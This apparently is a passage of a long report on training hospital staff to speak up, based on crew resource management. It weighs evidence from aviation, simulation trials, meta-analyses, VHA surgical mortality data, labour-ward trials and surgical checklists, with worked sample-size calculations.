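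Stopping can itself be dangerous. Blajev and Curtis report that one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. In 10,000 approaches, crews would face 350 to 400 unstable ones and currently go around in perhaps 10 to 20 of them. If they went around every time, 35 to 40 of the go-arounds would have potentially hazardous outcomes. That may still be worthwhile, because Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent about half of all accidents, though they describe the research behind such estimates as somewhat subjective. But an airline that wants more go-arounds also has to train its pilots to fly them well.

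Frequent false stops, like overused challenge phrases, can lead a team to ignore the rule, so someone should check whether the trigger is at fault. The Labor Management Partnership's *Empowered Employees Stop the Line for Safety* describes radiology technologists in South San Francisco who fill in a short form after each stop, which their team uses to fix whatever went wrong. The department reports a 50% fall in one category of events, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single unit with no comparison group. The forms are still a good idea, because a team could use them to check whether most of its false stops come from the same badly chosen trigger.

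## How to train people so that behaviour changes

Staff who attend a course on speaking up usually enjoy it and learn the phrases. But in some simulator studies, they were no more likely to challenge anyone afterwards than people who hadn't taken the course. Other courses have had better results, and the differences between them offer some limited guidance on design.

### What each part of a course is for

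Suppose Dr Smith's hospital wanted to prepare its operating teams for a mistake like the wrong-side mark. A full course would have five parts.

| Part | Invented example | What it aims to change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom explanation | A trainer explains CUS and the rule that the form, the mark and the scan must agree | What people know | People can pass a test on a phrase and never say it |
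| Role-play | Harvey asks a colleague playing Smith to stop, and the colleague brushes it off twice | Finding the words and pressing the point | Harvey knows in advance that Smith is wrong |
| Simulation with a planted error | Smith marks the wrong side of a mannequin during a routine case, without warning | Noticing a mistake and acting on it while busy | It takes up a senior's time |
| Debriefing | The trainer asks each person what they noticed and why they did or didn't speak | Insight into the real reason for silence | It can turn into a telling-off |
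| Repetition | The team faces a different error a few months later | Whether the habit lasts and carries over to new situations | Staff start to expect tests |

Role-play helps juniors who would notice a senior colleague's mistake but keep quiet, because it gets them used to saying something awkward. It helps much less with juniors who would defer to the senior colleague's judgement, because they already know from the instructions that the colleague is wrong. Only an exercise with a planted error makes them work that out for themselves.

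How the trainer runs the debriefing also matters. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) describes a study by Dufresne in which anaesthesia teams felt less psychologically safe when the person leading the debriefing made negative judgments. They also felt less safe when the leader mixed opinions with questions in the first ten minutes, although this mix, called "advocacy with inquiry", is a good way to word a challenge. These results may have arisen because leaders were more critical of teams that were already struggling. Still, there is no harm in beginning by asking people what they saw.

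### Hours in aviation and in hospitals

TeamSTEPPS, the US government's programme for hospitals, teaches communication, leadership, monitoring and mutual support, and includes CUS and the two-challenge rule. Hospitals usually send a few staff to learn how to teach it, and those staff then train their colleagues. The materials are free and hospitals can use as much or as little of them as they like, so the amount of practice nurses get can vary widely between hospitals that "have TeamSTEPPS".

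Aviation rules leave less choice about training. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*, guidance from the UK aviation regulator, pilots take an initial CRM course, further CRM training when they change airline or aircraft type, and recurrent training every year. The CAA's *GM2 ORO.CC.115(e) Crew resource management (CRM) training* sets minimum training hours for cabin crew.

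| | Aviation | A typical hospital using TeamSTEPPS |
|---|---|---|
| First course | Typically two or three days, with a UK minimum of six hours for cabin crew on larger aircraft | Roughly half a day, or an hour or two for a shortened version |
| Repetition | Every year | The hospital decides, and may not repeat it |
| Mixed groups | Pilots and cabin crew train together, for at least six hours over three years | The hospital decides |
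| Assessment | The US Navy evaluates every aviator's CRM skills in a real or simulated flight once a year | Optional questionnaires and observation forms |

The figure of two or three days and the Navy's yearly evaluation come from *Excuse me* (O'Connor, Byrne and colleagues, 2013), a study of junior doctors in Ireland. Other hospital courses vary widely in length. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions*, a review of programmes against unprofessional behaviour among healthcare staff, includes a single 45-minute session and a course of eight sessions of at least two hours each.

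Comparing hospitals with airlines can't show how much repeated training contributes, because pilots also work with standard procedures, share the danger with their captain and have had this training for decades. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that hospitals only need to copy the airlines' timetable. Trials are better evidence of what a course changes.

### Fifty minutes with experienced anaesthetists

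The best-known negative result comes from a Boston study, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2016). The participants were 71 fully trained anaesthetists on a compulsory crisis management course. The researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated case, and the other 36 to the same workshop afterwards. During the case, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist caused problems, and the researchers checked on video whether the participants spoke up.

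The two groups did not differ significantly in any of the three situations. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. The participants were fully qualified doctors, so being junior can't have been the whole problem.

In the debriefings, participants described what had held them back and what had helped. These are the five factors they mentioned most often on each side:

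| Hurdles | Enablers |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the issue | Realising that this was a moment to speak up |
| Stereotypes of others on the team | Having a set way of speaking up |
| Familiarity with the person | Familiarity with the person |
| Respect for the person's experience | Certainty about the consequences of speaking up |
| The repercussions they expected | A second opinion, or help |

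Several of these barriers are hard to remove in 50 minutes. Learning a set phrase doesn't make anyone more certain that a colleague is wrong, or less likely to defer to that colleague's experience. The juniors in Erlangen had rarely blamed their silence on not knowing what to say, so a workshop on wording probably wouldn't have helped most of them speak up.

Raemer and colleagues' conclusion that education alone was ineffective is slightly too strong. If each participant is counted as either speaking up or not, a trial with about 35 people in each group would reliably detect a rise in the share who speak up from 30% to about 63%, but would usually miss a rise from 30% to 45%. The workshop may therefore have helped a little, though it clearly didn't solve the problem.

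### The students in Alberta

A later trial added more practice. Researchers in Alberta, Canada, recruited 52 second-year students of respiratory therapy at two colleges. Respiratory therapists help manage patients' breathing and often work beside an anaesthetist. All the students learned about CUS in class, and the researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to do a computer simulation as well, which they could repeat as often as they liked. To complete it, they had to use CUS to persuade a doctor to treat a patient properly.

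About two weeks later, each student entered a simulated emergency in which a senior anaesthetist was making a third attempt to insert a breathing tube while the patient deteriorated. The anaesthetist ignored the first challenge and answered the second by claiming ultimate responsibility for what happened. To succeed, a student had to make three clear, direct challenges. In another simulation, six months after the computer practice, a doctor broke the rules on sterility while inserting a line into an artery.

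| Students who challenged successfully | With computer practice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First simulation | 18 of 23 (78%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| Second simulation | 9 of 16 (56%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was small, and the first result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 32. A third of the students also missed the second simulation.

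Results differed far more between the two colleges than between the two groups. At one college, 19 of 20 students succeeded in the first simulation, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. When the researchers asked staff why, they learned that an instructor who ran many of the simulations at the more successful college had encouraged students to challenge authority from the start of the programme. The other college had no such instructor. The researchers now think continuing mentorship may work better than any single exercise. That is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and the colleges may have differed in other ways. A proper test would give mentors to some colleges and not others.

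In the second simulation, the problem was instead that students often missed the doctor's breaches of sterile technique. The doctor used non-sterile gloves, then put the line on a non-sterile pad, and finally threw it in a bin, took it out and carried on. Of the 34 students, only five identified the gloves as a problem, six the pad and 15 the bin. Some looked straight at the doctor during a violation without reacting, and in the debriefing they couldn't remember seeing it, although almost all could explain why it was wrong. Their attention had been on their task of checking the ventilator.

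Only three of the 34 students used any part of CUS in the second simulation. The others may have forgotten it after six months, or thought the phrases too dramatic for a procedure that wasn't an emergency. Nine of the 25 returning students who had succeeded in the first simulation failed in the second. The scenario had also changed, so this doesn't show how quickly the training wore off.

### A small success in Zurich

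Some short courses appear to change behaviour, at least for an hour or so. In *U Can't Touch This* (2022), Schmutz, Grande and Sax had two-person teams anaesthetise a mannequin twice in a row. Each time, a doctor secretly working with the researchers broke minor hygiene rules. Between rounds, every team received information on hygiene. Eight of the 20 teams also thought about what usually stops them from speaking up and learned a simple procedure for doing so.

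Nobody spoke up in the first round. In the second, the teams with the extra training spoke up 13% more than the rest. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a brief conference abstract on very few teams, and it shows only what people did immediately after being told to speak up about hygiene and how to do it.

Participants rated their confidence that they would speak up at about 5.5 out of 7 at the start, and the training didn't change it. A hospital that relied on these ratings would have seen no need for a course, even though no participant objected to a breach of hygiene in the first round.

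### Results across many courses

O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 interventions in healthcare from 1999 to 2018 and found mixed results. They list five studies in which questioning, challenging, reporting or speaking up improved, three with mixed results and one with no effect. This list somewhat overstates the improvement, because it counts one course on error reporting as both improved and mixed, although the participants' questionnaires showed no significant change overall. Two of the other improvements were in survey answers, and another was a rise in reports about unprofessional behaviour. Researchers watched trained and untrained people handle a case in only one of the five studies, which tested a course on resuscitating newborn babies.

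In a trial by Pian-Smith and colleagues, trainee anaesthetists spoke up more after learning the two-challenge rule. The trainees knew they would have chances to practise speaking up, but they still did much less well than the researchers had expected.

Trials with nurses have also had mixed results. *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018) reports a randomised trial of simulation training in assertiveness, CUS and the two-challenge rule for nurses on maternity units, which found no difference in their speaking-up scores. But *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) combined 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' behaviour, though not their attitudes or confidence. It also found that the successful courses had structured content, several teaching methods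 and enough time.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026), in *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'*, describe the gains across several reviews as modest, uneven and difficult to sustain. They also interviewed 17 healthcare professionals in Dubai, some of whom, mostly residents, saw speaking up as a threat to their professional survival. If those interviewees are right about their hospital, rehearsal won't remove the risk. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* similarly concludes that communication training isn't enough. Its team gave nurses a simpler way to escalate concerns, but warned that hospitals can't assume staff have absorbed even the training on how to use it.

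### How a failed course can look like a success

Trainers often judge courses on Donald Kirkpatrick's four levels: whether people liked the course, whether they learned anything, whether they behave differently and whether results improve. A course can do well on the first two levels and change nothing at work.

O'Connor and colleagues measured the first three levels at University Hospital Galway. They taught interns, doctors in their first year after medical school, in 90-minute sessions of six to twelve people. The interns learned techniques from aviation and watched four short films in which senior doctors described a difficult situation from their own early careers and what they could have done better. The group discussed each film after watching it. In all, 110 interns attended, but far fewer completed each of the later measurements.

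| Average score | Before the course | After the course | Interns who hadn't taken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | – | 4.35 | – |
| Knowledge test | 44.7 | 59.2 | 43.9 |
| Attitude to speaking up to seniors | 2.79 | 3.27 | 2.98 |
| Attitude to speaking up about stress | 3.91 | 3.88 | 3.81 |
| Telling a patient about an error | 23.5 | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| Telling a relative about a death | 27.6 | 27.7 | 25.4 |

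Interns were very satisfied with the course, and the gain in knowledge was statistically significant. Scores for attitudes towards speaking up to seniors also rose significantly, from 2.79 to 3.27, but the interns surveyed before and after the course were largely different people. Among the 46 who answered both times, the change wasn't significant, and trained interns didn't differ significantly from untrained ones. Behaviour did not change significantly in either exercise. O'Connor and colleagues blamed the short course and the lack of practice and feedback, and called for future courses to include practice and feedback.

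However, the exercises tested how interns broke bad news, not whether they would challenge a senior. In one, the intern had to tell a patient that a surgeon had started a hernia repair on the wrong side, and in the other, to tell a woman that her father had died. The researchers wanted to know whether the skills carried over to other difficult conversations, and apparently the skills didn't. An intern could have done badly in both exercises and still have become readier to question a consultant. The Galway trial is therefore probably weaker evidence against training than it first appears, though it doesn't show that training works either.

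Participants' requests are a poor guide to improving such a course. About 39% of participants in Galway wanted more films of senior doctors, while only a few suggested role-play, the kind of practice the researchers thought the course lacked.

Many evaluations only collect trainees' opinions. In *Implementing an Interprofessional Simulation Program for Paediatric Patient Safety*, 98% of survey respondents rated the training favourably, and 81% expected it to reduce medical errors. *Speak Up! Simulation Workshop* evaluated a course that dealt with insulting remarks. About half of those who replied said they had become more likely to speak up, and none said less likely. But only 80 of the 151 trainees replied, and those who did may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

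Trainees' preference for more realistic training can be a misleading sign that it works. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* describes a Swiss trial by Stutz and colleagues that compared simulation with video for teaching hygiene to operating-room staff. Participants liked the simulation much more and said they were more willing to speak up, but neither method significantly improved their knowledge or psychological safety.

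Longer programmes can have the same measurement problem. Walther (2022) reports on a long programme that combined several kinds of training. Staff scored 5.9 on a questionnaire about speaking up, against a benchmark of 5.2. This may reflect a real improvement, but the score depends on what staff believed about their own conduct, and the people in Zurich were also confident about theirs.

### Designing a course

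Senior staff should take part in the training, not just open it. O'Donovan and McAuliffe recommend visible support from leaders and training for mixed professions. In one of the studies they reviewed, nurses watched videos of senior staff who said they expected and supported speaking up, then discussed the barriers and made plans. The nurses' survey scores improved, while those of a control group did not. None of these trials compared the same course with and without seniors in the room, so the case for including them rests mostly on judgment. The case is still strong, because one sharp reply from a surgeon who has never practised being interrupted can stop a trained nurse from speaking up again.

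Training together won't affect everyone equally. In another Swiss experiment, a speaking-up intervention for different professions changed nurses' behaviour but not residents'. Juniors may also be reluctant to make their first clumsy attempts in front of the person who writes their reference. A sensible compromise is to let them practise the phrases among themselves, then bring in the seniors for the simulation and debriefing. Seniors should rehearse their own part, which is to stop, thank the speaker and answer with a reason.

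The trials give better guidance on what to rehearse. The Alberta students needed practice in watching someone else's work while doing their own, so the exercise should give each person a real task and put the error slightly outside it. It should also include a brush-off, since many people give up after one attempt. Trainers should vary the error, or staff will learn to look only for wrong-side marks. In some cases the senior should do something unusual but correct. Otherwise the easiest way to pass is to object to everything, and the team gets no practice in accepting a good explanation. This last suggestion is a judgment that the trials didn't test.

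Nobody knows the best interval between sessions. Airlines repeat CRM training every year, but that is a regulatory convention, and the Alberta trial can't separate forgetting from a change of scenario. People forget unused skills, and hospital trainees often move to a new department within months, so a year is probably too long. Here is one possible plan for Smith's department:

| When | Session | What trainers record |
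|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Three hours: phrases, stop rules, role-play, a planted error and a debriefing | Who noticed the error, and who objected |
| Week 4 | A 30-minute drill in the team's own operating room, with a new error | The same, and how the senior replied |
| Months 4, 7 and 10 | Another 30-minute drill, sometimes with no error | The same, and any mistaken challenges |

This comes to five hours in the first year, an hour less than the UK minimum for a cabin crew member's first course. The intervals are guesses, and a department should change them if its results drop between drills.

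A hospital should also not read too much into a few drills. If juniors object to six of 20 planted errors before the course and nine of 20 after it, the difference could easily be luck. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, the hospital would need to test about 93 juniors before the course and another 93 after it. Most departments are too small for that, but several hospitals could use the same scenarios and pool their results.

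## How to tell whether errors fall

A department could carry out this whole plan, see far more juniors object to planted errors, and still harm as many patients as before. Seniors might ignore the objections, or most of the harm might come from mistakes nobody noticed. Finding out whether errors fall requires counting errors, which is much harder than counting objections.

### The evidence at four levels

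Researchers also use Kirkpatrick's four levels to sort the evidence on CRM as a whole. The definitions in this table follow *Nontechnical skills training in intensive care units*, and the examples are invented for Dr Smith's department.

| Level | Question | Example | Evidence on CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Did people like the course? | A feedback form | Consistently favourable |
| Learning | Did their knowledge, skills or attitudes change? | A quiz on the stop rule | Mostly favourable, but the size varies |
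| Behaviour | Do they act differently at work? | The share of planted errors that someone objects to | Mostly favourable, but often from simulators or people's own accounts |
| Results | Did errors, harm or costs fall? | Wrong-side incisions, or deaths within 30 days | Unclear |

Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour in the intended direction. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether the training had made flying safer, and they criticised many evaluations for collecting data at only one level (reactions, learning, behaviour or safety).

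In *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), Salas, Wilson and colleagues reviewed another 28 accounts, this time from medicine and other dangerous industries as well as aviation. The results for learning and behaviour were now mixed, and the effect on safety was still unknown.

Two meta-analyses pooled evaluations of crew resource management training to estimate its effects. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) included 16 evaluations, and *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) included 20 from acute hospital care.

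| | O'Connor and colleagues | O'Dea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions, out of 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Knowledge | Medium effect | Large effect (1.05) |
| Attitudes | Large effect | Small effect (0.22) |
| Behaviour | Large effect | Large effect (1.25) |
| Results | Not analysed | Not enough evidence |

The figures in brackets are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.25 puts the average trained person ahead of about 89% of untrained people, and an effect of 0.22 puts them ahead of about 59%.

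An effect of 1.25 on behaviour is surprisingly large, given how little some speaking-up courses achieved in trials. The most likely explanation is that "behaviour" covers far more than challenging a senior. A team that shares information and divides tasks better will get a higher score even if nobody contradicts the surgeon. O'Dea and colleagues also called for more robust research designs, so the true effect may be smaller.

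*What Do We Really Know About Crew Resource Management in Healthcare?* (Buljac-Samardžić, Dekker-van Doorn and Maynard, 2021) examined 16 earlier reviews, then 106 studies published from 2006 to 2019. All 106 studies reported a benefit on at least one level. This record is too good to take at face value, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish disappointing results, as the reviewers acknowledge, and because most of the studies measured several skills at once. If a course changed nothing, researchers who tested ten unrelated skills would still have about a 22% chance of finding a "significant" improvement in at least one.

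Only 28 of the 106 studies measured results such as complications or deaths, and their findings were mixed. Some of the evidence on behaviour was trainees' own impressions of how they had changed. The courses had little in common except the name and lasted from half a day to a couple of weeks. Two 2014 reviews of hospital CRM covered 42 studies between them, but only two of those studies appeared in both. A hospital therefore can't assume the average effect applies to the course it is thinking of buying.

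Newer work has some of the same weaknesses. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* rates the evidence on knowledge as low to moderate in quality. Seven of the eight studies behind that rating had no control group and compared staff before and after a course.

### What accident records show

Airlines have trained crews in CRM for more than four decades, and investigators kept records throughout. For a student project at Purdue University, *The Transformation of CRM-based Training and it Effects on Aviation Safety*, Rudari, Spence and colleagues searched the NTSB's database for keywords that suggest a CRM failure, then divided the number of accidents and incidents they found by the number of commercial departures. The rate climbed for decades, peaked in 1997 at 10.11 per million departures, and then fell. The students concluded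 that CRM training had reduced human error, and suggested that airlines had complied with the new policies at first but taken years to apply them in practice.

This is weak evidence. The rate kept rising for 16 years after United launched its programme in 1981, and an explanation that allows a delay of any length can fit almost any curve that eventually falls. The keywords are also a problem, because investigators probably used CRM vocabulary more often in their reports as CRM became fashionable. That would make CRM failures seem more common even if crews' behaviour hadn't changed. The students also accepted results with a p-value of up to 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05.

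Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, studied 558 mishaps at US airlines between 1983 and 2002. Pilot error played a part in 180 of them. Scientific American printed these rates from the study:

| Mishaps per 10 million flights | 1983–1987 | 1998–2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pilot error | 14.2 | 8.5 | 40% |
| Flawed decisions | 6.2 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Poor crew interaction | 2.8 | 0.9 | 68% |
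| Mishandled wind or runway conditions | 2.5 | 0.54 | 78% |

Poor crew interaction declined, as one would expect if CRM worked, but mishandled wind and runway conditions declined even more. Better technology probably explains much of that larger decline, since airlines acquired equipment during those years that detects dangerous wind shear. They also got better simulators and better warnings of approaching ground. Baker and colleagues note that many interventions against pilot error arrived in recent decades, and their figures don't show how much each contributed.

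These rates are also based on few mishaps. US airlines make very roughly ten million flights a year, so a rate of 0.9 mishaps per 10 million flights means only about five mishaps in five years. If investigators had classified two or three of them differently, the trend would look quite different.

The two studies also differ widely on how common such failures are. The Purdue students' peak rate for CRM failures is about seven times the highest rate that Baker and colleagues found for pilot error of every kind. Both teams used NTSB records, but the students counted incidents as well as accidents and relied on keywords. Any trend in "CRM-related accidents" therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as one.

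### How many flights a fair comparison needs

Even if every accident were classified correctly, there would be too few for a reliable comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents CRM can prevent happen once in 2 million flights, and that training halves that rate. A researcher compares equal numbers of flights with untrained and trained crews, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

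1. The square root of a count of rare, independent events varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5, whatever the count. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.
2. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. This is 2.8 × 0.71, or about 1.98.
3. If the untrained group expects m accidents, the trained group expects m/2. The difference between the square roots is √m − √(m/2), which equals 0.293√m.
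4. Setting 0.293√m equal to 1.98 gives m ≈ 46. The comparison therefore needs about 46 accidents among untrained crews and 23 among trained ones.
5. At one accident per 2 million flights, 46 accidents take about 92 million flights, and the trained group needs as many again.

That adds up to about eighteen years of flights by every US airline. The numbers get much worse if training is less effective:

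| True reduction | Accidents, untrained | Accidents, trained | Flights in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 23 | About 90 million |
| 30% | 147 | 103 | About 290 million |
| 20% | 352 | 281 | About 700 million |

Nobody could run an experiment comparing trained and untrained crews today, because regulators require the training and few comparable untrained crews are left. Researchers can compare one period with another, but over so many years the aircraft, airports and warning systems change too. A fall in accidents at a single airline after a new course is therefore almost no evidence that the course worked. An accident soon after the course doesn't show that it failed, either.

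By contrast, drills with planted errors can detect a useful rise in juniors' objections with fewer than 200 people. This is a good reason to measure behaviour, but it doesn't show how much speaking up affects errors.

### Surgical deaths at veterans' hospitals

Deaths after major surgery are common enough to compare between groups. If there are 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and patients' risks are independent, the same method gives a requirement of about 26,000 operations in each group to detect an 18% fall.

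In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) analysed 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs for former members of the US armed forces. Of these hospitals, 74 had introduced a team training programme and 34 had not yet.

Each hospital in the programme spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. Among other things, they learned to challenge one another over safety risks. Hospitals then had to use checklists to brief teams before operations and debrief them afterwards, and coaches phoned the hospitals four times over the following year.

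| | Trained hospitals | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, before | 17 | 15 |
| Deaths per 1,000 operations, after | 14 | 14 |
| Fall in the death rate | 18% | 7% |

The main weakness is that the VHA didn't choose the order of training at random. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates according to how ready their hospitals were, so keener hospitals may have gone first. The trained hospitals also started with a higher death rate, and both groups finished at the same rate. Hospitals that have had an unusually bad year tend to improve in the next one whatever they do, which may explain part of the difference.

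The fall was statistically significant in the trained hospitals and not in the others, but this doesn't establish that the two falls differ. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the difference between them. When Neily and colleagues compared trained hospitals with others of similar death rates, size and complexity, the decline was about 50% greater in the trained hospitals, and the difference was statistically significant. Matching can't account for unmeasured differences, such as an energetic new chief of surgery.

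The figures also cover different periods, 2006 to 2007 for the untrained hospitals and 2007 to 2008 for 32 of the 74 trained hospitals. If surgery became safer throughout the VHA in 2008 for some other reason, some of that improvement may have been attributed to the training.

Neily and colleagues also found about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital spent in the programme. This supports the view that the programme helped, though hospitals that had been in it longer were often also measured later. The study is good evidence that a large, well-supported programme can save lives. However, the 18% is probably too high an estimate of the programme's effect, since deaths were apparently falling a little elsewhere too.

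### A randomised trial in labour wards

In *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care*, Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007) assigned hospitals at random so that keen ones would not simply go first. Seven American hospitals trained their labour ward staff, 1,307 people in all, and eight others served as controls. The training took about four hours and drew on CRM. The main measure was the share of deliveries with at least one of ten bad outcomes for mother or baby, ranging from death to a severe tear.

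| Deliveries with a bad outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained hospitals | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Control hospitals | 9.4% | 7.2% |

The trained hospitals improved, but the control hospitals improved more, and the difference between the two groups after the training was not statistically significant. If Nielsen and colleagues had studied only the trained hospitals, as many evaluators do, they might have reported a modest success.

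The trial can't show that the training was useless either. Its confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.6 to 3.2 percentage points, which is compatible with a large benefit and with considerable harm. The interval is this wide despite 28,536 deliveries because the researchers assigned hospitals rather than mothers, and mothers at the same hospital share its staff, habits and way of recording outcomes. Another thousand deliveries at the same hospital add much less information than a new hospital would.

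Statisticians adjust for similar outcomes within a hospital using a "design effect" of 1 + (n − 1) × ICC, where n is the number of deliveries per hospital and the ICC measures how similar those outcomes are. After the training, the 15 hospitals recorded 20,863 deliveries, or about 1,391 each, and the ICC was 0.015. The design effect was therefore 1 + 1,390 × 0.015, or about 22. Dividing 20,863 by 22 gives about 950, so the trial was roughly as precise as one with 950 independent deliveries. Nielsen and colleagues calculated that a future trial would need 11 to 13 hospitals in each group to detect even a 40% reduction.

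The choice of outcome also made success less likely. Severe tears and unplanned admissions to newborn intensive care were more common than all the other bad outcomes combined, and better communication might do little to prevent a tear. Without those two outcomes, the rate of bad outcomes was 2.3% in trained hospitals and 2.2% in the others. The researchers also tracked outcomes for only five months. They later found that a significant decline might take 9 to 12 months, based on results from the hospital that coordinated the trial, which used the same approach.

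One of 11 measures of speed improved significantly. Trained hospitals took 21 minutes to begin an emergency caesarean after deciding on it, compared with 33 minutes in the other hospitals. With 11 independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about 43% of the time, so this may be luck. If the improvement is real, Nielsen and colleagues suspect it came from the standing emergency teams that the trained hospitals set up. Those teams settle in advance who responds to an emergency, which has little to do with challenging a senior.

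Later randomised trials have not shown convincingly that training reduces harm. Buljac-Samardžić and colleagues describe a trial by Fransen and colleagues in which simulation training for obstetric teams did not change an overall measure of complications. Fewer babies were injured when a shoulder got stuck during birth, but more mothers needed invasive treatment for severe bleeding. Duclos and colleagues tested CRM training for surgical teams that already used a checklist. According to *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, deaths fell in both groups with no significant difference between them, though the estimate was again imprecise.

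The same review shows why it is useful to keep measuring after an apparent success. At a hospital studied by Forse and colleagues, the surgical death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months of team training, then rose to 1.5% a year later. Because the study had no control group, this pattern could reflect either a benefit that wore off or ordinary variation.

### Surgical checklists

Surgical checklists guide pauses such as the time-out. Two large studies of the World Health Organization's checklist came to very different conclusions.

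Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

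| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | About 106,000 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths in the eight cities fell by nearly half, a statistically significant change. In Ontario they fell by 8.5%, which was not significant. The Ontario study was large enough to detect a drop of nearly half, because its confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

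Both studies compared patients before and after without a control group, as Neily and colleagues point out about Haynes. Anything else that changed at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the result, including the presence of researchers watching. In Ontario, a general trend could have hidden a small benefit or made one seem to exist.

Haynes and colleagues worked with a few volunteer hospitals, some of them in poor countries where basic steps had often been missing, whereas Ontario required its hospitals to report on their use of the checklist. The Ontario hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but someone can tick every box without the team stopping to do the checks. Berry and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a South Carolina programme that tried to address this problem, with twelve parts intended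 to change how teams behave as well as give them a form. Ontario is a better guide than the Haynes study for a well-equipped hospital that plans to do little more than hand out a checklist.

Other studies haven't settled the disagreement. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 of them. In one, by Tillman and colleagues, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. But infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though the rise was not statistically significant, and the overall infection rate and the death rate hardly changed.

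Comparisons based on how well teams follow a checklist need particular care. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links a checklist to a 62% reduction in deaths. If teams skip steps mostly in emergencies, patients with an incomplete checklist will die more often even if the checklist has no effect.

### The effect of speaking up alone

None of these studies shows how many lives juniors save by challenging seniors. The VHA hospitals introduced briefings, debriefings, checklists and coaching together. When staff described harm they had avoided, most of their examples were problems found in a briefing, such as a patient on blood thinners or a missing implant. Mentioning a missing implant doesn't take courage, and the surgeon may be glad to hear about it. Fewer than half of the trained hospitals (35 of 74) reported better communication among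 operating-room staff.

Invented numbers illustrate why speaking up alone probably has a small effect on deaths. Suppose 100 patients die after surgery.

| Step | Deaths remaining in the chain |
|---|---|
| A correctable error contributed to 40 of them | 40 |
| Someone noticed the error in half of those cases | 20 |
| Half of the people who noticed kept quiet | 10 |
| Training gets a fifth of those people to speak | 2 |
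| The senior acts in time in half of those cases | 1 |

In this example, the training prevents 1% of deaths. By the method used for the flights, detecting that reduction from a starting rate of 17 deaths per 1,000 would take about 9 million operations in each group. Different assumptions would change the result, but because the effects of the steps are multiplied together, a small effect at any one step limits the total.

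If the VHA's programme really prevented about a tenth of deaths, the chain also suggests that it worked partly through means other than speaking up. For example, a briefing can prevent an error before anyone has to challenge it. An organisation that copies only the speaking-up part of CRM shouldn't expect the results of the full programme.

To isolate the effect of speaking up, researchers would have to give every team the same briefings and checklists, then randomly choose half to practise challenging and answering challenges. The trial by Duclos and colleagues comes fairly close, because it added training to an existing checklist, but the training covered CRM in general. A British programme, *Safer Delivery of Surgical Services*, compared teamwork training, changes to working procedures, and combinations of the two. Changing the procedures alone did not improve team performance. Only teamwork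 training combined with "lean" redesign, a method from manufacturing for removing waste and obstacles, greatly improved both teamwork and technical performance. The researchers couldn't show that patients did better, and had not expected to in a study of that size.

This result makes sense. A nurse may learn to say that an instrument is missing, but she will have to say it every morning if the supply room never sends the right tray.

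### Why reported errors may rise

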